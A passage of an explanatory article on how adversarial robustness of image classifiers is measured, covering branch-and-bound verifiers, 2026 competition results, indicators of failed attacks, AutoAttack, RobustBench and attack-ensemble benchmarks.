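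In a deep network, slack in one layer widens the bounds in the next. On small MNIST networks not trained for verification, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best relaxation methods of the time certified less than half the true ℓ∞ distance.

### Branch and bound

When the relaxed bound is too weak, a verifier can split an undecided unit into its two cases and bound each case separately. With a budget of 1.7, the relaxed score in the example can fall to −0.57, which proves nothing either way. Splitting the second unit settles the question:

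- If the unit is off, the score is 3 − ReLU(x₁). Since x₁ can't exceed 2.7, the score is at least 0.3.
- If the unit is on, x₂ is at least 1. This uses up part of the budget, so x₁ now lies between −0.37 and 2.37. Relaxing the first unit with these tighter limits shows that the score is at least 0.11.

Both cases are safe, so no perturbation of length 1.7 or less succeeds. If either case's lower bound had stayed below zero, the verifier would have split the first unit as well. The search ends when every case has a positive lower bound, when it finds an actual adversarial example, or when time runs out. Once all units are split, each remaining case is a single activation region, so the search always ends given enough time, but it can take up to 2ⁿ cases. To find the smallest perturbation, the verifier repeats the search with different budgets.

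Reluplex was an early method of this kind. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that general logic solvers may try both cases of every ReLU, and that Reluplex delays splitting a unit into its two cases. Reluplex lets the values of some units temporarily violate the ReLU rule, tries to repair them, and splits a unit only when repairs keep failing. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as a form of branch and bound that gives no subproblem priority over the others.

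Newer verifiers compute weaker bounds much faster and process many cases at once on a GPU. For an undecided unit, y ≥ αz holds for every slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, therefore adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

Thirteen programs entered the competition, whose results came out in July 2026. In the main track, α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 2,279. The table shows, for nine of the benchmarks, how many questions α,β-CROWN settled.

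| Task | Network | Proved safe | Errors found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 ReLU units | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware detection | Convolutional, ReLU, up to 1.5 million parameters | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Power-grid control | ReLU, sigmoid and trigonometric functions, up to 680,000 parameters | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, ReLU and max pooling, 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
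| CIFAR-100 | Residual, ReLU, up to 3.8 million parameters | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual, ReLU, 3.6 million parameters | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet | Convolutional, trained for certification | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small vision transformers, up to 76,000 parameters | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Binary networks with sign activations, up to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |

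Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance networks. Some of the questions about these networks originally took days to answer, but three programs now answer each of the 186 within 116 seconds.

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow changes to only one pixel, which leaves most units fixed as active or inactive. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers use softmax, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. Networks with sign activations were the hardest to certify, and no program proved any of the traffic-sign questions safe.

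The organisers of several image benchmarks had removed easy cases, so these shares are not robust accuracies. For the transformers, they had also removed the images on which a strong attack succeeded. The program ACT reported all 200 transformer questions as safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. This result is hard to judge because the set has almost no known errors, so wrong "safe" answers would go unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

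Rounding adds further uncertainty near the boundary. Many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the computation can change the result in borderline cases.

For most of the image-network cases that attacks leave unresolved, what remains is to prove that no error exists. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant, searched for errors with projected gradient descent. It found 33 on CIFAR-100 and 11 on the networks trained for certification, matching α,β-CROWN on both. On TinyImageNet it found 35, while α,β-CROWN found 38. Attacks can still miss many errors when those errors are hard to reach. On a synthetic benchmark that hides errors from gradient attacks, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

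A larger test shows how close the two kinds of bound now are. It ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images, using six networks trained for certification. The true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that the verifier proved safe and that share plus the share left undecided.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Proved robust | Highest possible robust accuracy |
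|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

The gap is below 1.4 points at 8/255 but reaches 14 points for the wide network at 2/255, so nobody yet knows which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at that smaller budget.

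The narrow gaps come with lower accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 network that Pan and colleagues attacked kept 73.59% accuracy at 8/255, about twice what any network in the table can have. That figure is only an upper bound, and it belongs to a much larger network that wasn't trained for certification. The difference therefore combines the accuracy lost through certified training with any errors that the attacks on the larger network missed.

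## Judging what a failed attack shows

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by measuring the perturbation and running the network on the perturbed input. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either the input has no adversarial example within the budget or the search missed one. For a deep network, distinguishing these cases requires a certified lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, and verifiers can't yet produce a useful bound for many of the networks people want to test.

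A tester can still look for signs of a poor search. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several of these signs into automatic tests, which they call indicators.

### Checks on the search

Before the attack, the quickest check is to compute the input gradient for a few images (Pintor and colleagues used ten). If the gradient is exactly zero or the software returns an error, the loss has saturated or some layer has no usable derivative. This check misses gradients that are tiny or only partly zero, so it helps to count the zero entries too. Croce and Hein did this for the neural level sets model and found that almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero.

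A gradient can also be large but useless. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image. If these losses differ from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average, the gradient there is probably noise. Randomised defences fail this test, and so do networks whose loss is very jagged. The averaging that Athalye and colleagues used against randomised defences helps in both cases. For a jagged loss, the attacker can average over nearby points.

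Next, the tester runs the attack with no limit except the range of pixel values. It should succeed on every image, because the attacker can now turn any image into one from another class. If it fails on some images, it has got stuck, as it did on the ballot-scanner networks when their gradients rounded to zero. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the attack works well at small budgets, since it can easily find misclassified images far from the original and still miss closer ones.

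Running the attack at several budgets gives another check. A larger budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the true robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack missed errors at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one. Counting each success at all larger budgets removes the rise from the graph but doesn't improve the attack. This check can't expose failures in minimum-norm attacks, because they record one distance per image and a curve drawn from those distances can't rise.

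If more steps lower robust accuracy, the original search was too short. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss found so far and flag a run if its last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. For example, if the attack improves its loss by 2 in total and by 0.05 in the last ten steps, the share is 2.5% and the run needs more steps. A flat curve can also mean that the attack is jumping back and forth between two points, so the tester should vary the step size as well. If a logit margin loss works much better than cross-entropy, saturation is a likely cause.

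Some attacks find an adversarial example but fail to return it. Pintor and colleagues discovered that the projected gradient attacks in four popular software libraries returned the last point of the search, even when only an earlier point had fooled the network. Returning the best point found during the search fixes this.

The last comparison is with attacks that don't use the target's gradients. The tester can compute adversarial examples on a similar network and transfer them, or run a random search such as Square Attack. Both use less information about the target than a white-box attack, so if either finds many errors that the gradient attack missed, the target's gradients are probably misleading. A failed transfer attack is much weaker evidence, because examples that fool one network often don't fool another.

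### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues used their indicators to repair the evaluations of seven published defences, with 100 test images for each. The table gives robust accuracies. For JPEG compression, the first three figures come from attacks on the network without the compression step.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
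|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Saturated softmax | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noisy gradients | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | Random gradients | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | Tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
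| Deep neural rejection | Too few steps, stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For comparison, an adversarially trained network kept 48% accuracy under an ordinary projected gradient attack, and no indicator fired.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can change which ones are kept. The repaired attack averages the loss over 2,000 random points, takes more steps and returns the best result. Two indicators of attack failure still fired for some images, a sign that even the 9% accuracy measured under this attack was too high.

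The original test of the JPEG defence used DeepFool to attack the undefended network. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, so the slight change from compression can restore the correct class. The repaired attack includes the compression, replaces it with a smooth function on the backward pass, and optimizes for high confidence in the wrong class.

Neither Auto-PGD loss was reliable on its own. DLR broke defensive distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, but did much worse than cross-entropy on the detector and on deep neural rejection. Deep neural rejection gives nearly equal scores to inputs unlike its training data, which makes DLR's denominator almost zero.

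An indicator can also fire when the reported figure is about right. The unlimited-budget check failed on six other published models, and Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. For one of these models, a network trained with extra unlabelled images, Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 59% with cross-entropy and 55% with DLR. The RobustBench leaderboard still lists 59.53% as the lowest known figure for that defence, so an attack can evidently get stuck at a huge budget and work well at the usual one.

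### What AutoAttack's four parts contribute

Instead of choosing a loss and settings for each defence, a tester can run several different attacks with fixed settings. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. They offered it as a minimal test for new defences and did not consider it the strongest possible attack. The standard version runs four attacks in order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

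1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, for 100 steps against each of nine rival classes.
3. FAB, for 100 steps against each of nine rival classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 evaluations of the network.

AutoAttack's four attacks have different weaknesses. The two Auto-PGD runs use losses that fail on different models, FAB doesn't maximize a loss, and Square Attack only changes random squares of the image, so it needs no gradient. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

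*Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each part adds by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on three adversarially trained networks and one k-winners-take-all network. The table gives the share of images misclassified after each stage, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and random starting points. The last column counts forward and backward passes per image for the Wide ResNet.

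| Attacks run so far | Wide ResNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer | k-winners-take-all | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% | 196 |
| + Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% | 1,440 |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% | 6,683 |

On the three adversarially trained networks, the two Auto-PGD attacks found nearly every error. FAB found an error on one more image in 1,000 on one network, and Square Attack found no more, although together they used nearly four fifths of the passes on the Wide ResNet. Random starting points made almost no difference to the final result on these three networks. On the k-winners-take-all network, however, Square Attack added almost ten points.

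These figures show what each attack adds to the attacks run before it. FAB runs only on images that ten runs of Auto-PGD have failed on, so it might look much stronger if it ran first.

Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two Auto-PGD attacks on standard robust models, and the full sequence of attacks when the tester suspects gradient masking. But skipping Square Attack removes one of the checks that would raise that suspicion. Running it on a small sample of the images that withstand both Auto-PGD attacks would keep the check with a fraction of the computation.

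### The leaderboard

RobustBench ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy. It runs AutoAttack on each model and also records the lowest robust accuracy from any other evaluation it accepts. On its software page, the project invites better attacks and evaluations adapted to particular defences.

The current top model on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is a Wide ResNet from 2024, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack. Pan and colleagues reached a slightly lower figure that the leaderboard doesn't list, so even its "best known" column can be out of date.

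For most models, AutoAttack's figure is also the best known. The exceptions are mostly small, but some would change a reader's opinion of a defence:

| Defence | Network it builds on | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | none | 18.50% | 7.40% |

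MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network. It removes small variations of the hidden features around their mean, and the gradient through anything it removes is zero. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks on RobustBench by about two points each. But when Auto-PGD used a replacement gradient for the operator, both networks scored slightly lower than they had without MeanSparse. RobustBench marks evaluations in which AutoAttack may be unreliable, but it did not mark either of these.

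The neural ODE defence seemed to add almost five points of robust accuracy to the network it builds on. The whole gain disappeared when the defended network was tested on adversarial examples that Auto-PGD had computed on the original network. For the k-winners-take-all network, 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Measured robustness also depends on the test images. Xie and colleagues collected a million images from the web and found that ImageNet models' robustness on them differed substantially from their robustness on the usual test set.

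### How close an attack comes to the best one known

Robust accuracy at one budget doesn't show how much a stronger attack could still lower it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, estimate this by comparing each attack with the combined results of many. They run every attack on the same images and record the smallest successful perturbation that any of them finds for each image. This gives a combined curve of robust accuracy against ε. If ε₀ is the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, an attack's optimality on a model is

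(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*),

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no error within ε₀ scores 0.

The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, with any size above ε₀ counted as ε₀ and images that were misclassified from the start counted as zero. For example, if four correctly classified images have smallest known perturbations of sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an attack finds perturbations of sizes 1, 2, 4 and 4, the averages are 2.5 for the combined results and 2.75 for the attack. The attack's optimality is then (4 − 2.75)/(4 − 2.5), or 83%. If the last image had needed a perturbation of size 40, the same error on the third image would have given a score of 99%. One very robust image widens the scale, so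 a score can be close to 100% despite sizeable errors on fragile images.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine models, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They kept the best adversarial example each attack found, regardless of what the attack's code returned. No attack reached an average optimality of 100% in any norm. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% for ℓ0, 93.2% for ℓ1, 92.9% for ℓ2 and 97.6% for ℓ∞.

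Different implementations of the same attack could give very different results. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9% and the version in the ART library scored about 26%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, and it ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. That library uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. A tester whose attack fails should therefore check the library's default settings before crediting the defence.

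### Building a set of attacks

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation among several. Their *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) uses 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 of the models to choose the attacks and the other 13 to test that choice.

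The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks. Each could start from the original image, and most could also start from five random points. All could also target any of the nine leading rival classes, and any wrong prediction counted as a success. Starting with no attacks, a greedy procedure repeatedly gave more passes to the run that raised average optimality most per added pass. It stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image.

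The table compares the largest sets with AutoAttack on the 13 models not used in the choice. The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

| Norm | Average optimality of the new set | Matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | Matched or beat it at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 98.94% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
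| ℓ2 | 99.56% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 99.57% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Because AutoAttack works at one budget at a time, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines, which makes its whole-curve scores approximate. At the standard budget, where no interpolation is needed, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger under ℓ∞. It also averaged at most 6,691 passes per image on any of these models, so anyone who wants a single ℓ∞ figure at the standard budget gains nothing by switching.

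A curve over a range of budgets is more informative when the budget is uncertain. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Robustness in one norm was also a poor guide to robustness in the others. The CIFAR-10 network that ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

The 12,000 passes went to these kinds of run:

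| Norm | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Runs against a chosen rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the procedure selected Auto-PGD with both cross-entropy and DLR losses, along with at least one other attack. Part of this variety was unavoidable because each run was limited to 1,000 passes. But even with a total of 4,000 passes, enough for four full runs, every set combined two or three different attacks. A tester who uses all the available computation on one attack with one loss and one starting point will therefore probably miss errors that the same computation could have found.

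Surprisingly, almost none of the ℓ∞ runs were targeted, even though the targeted part of AutoAttack found most of the errors that cross-entropy had missed. Restarts with DLR may find the same errors, but Scionis and colleagues didn't test this.

Scionis and colleagues combine the results of all the attacks in their pool into an "attack frontier", so it is only the best result known. These attacks all follow the network's gradients. If a defence misleads them all in the same way, they can all score 100% while missing most of the adversarial examples. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't evaluate such defences faithfully and suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

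They also propose a way to reject a weak defence early. Suppose the 4,000-pass curve of a new defence B lies entirely below the 12,000-pass curve of an established defence A. More passes can only lower B's curve, so they conclude that B is less robust and needs no further testing. This conclusion is reasonable when the gap is large, but the curves alone don't prove it, because A's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack could push it below B's. Proving that A is more robust at a given budget requires a certified lower bound on A's robust accuracy that exceeds the robust accuracy measured for B.
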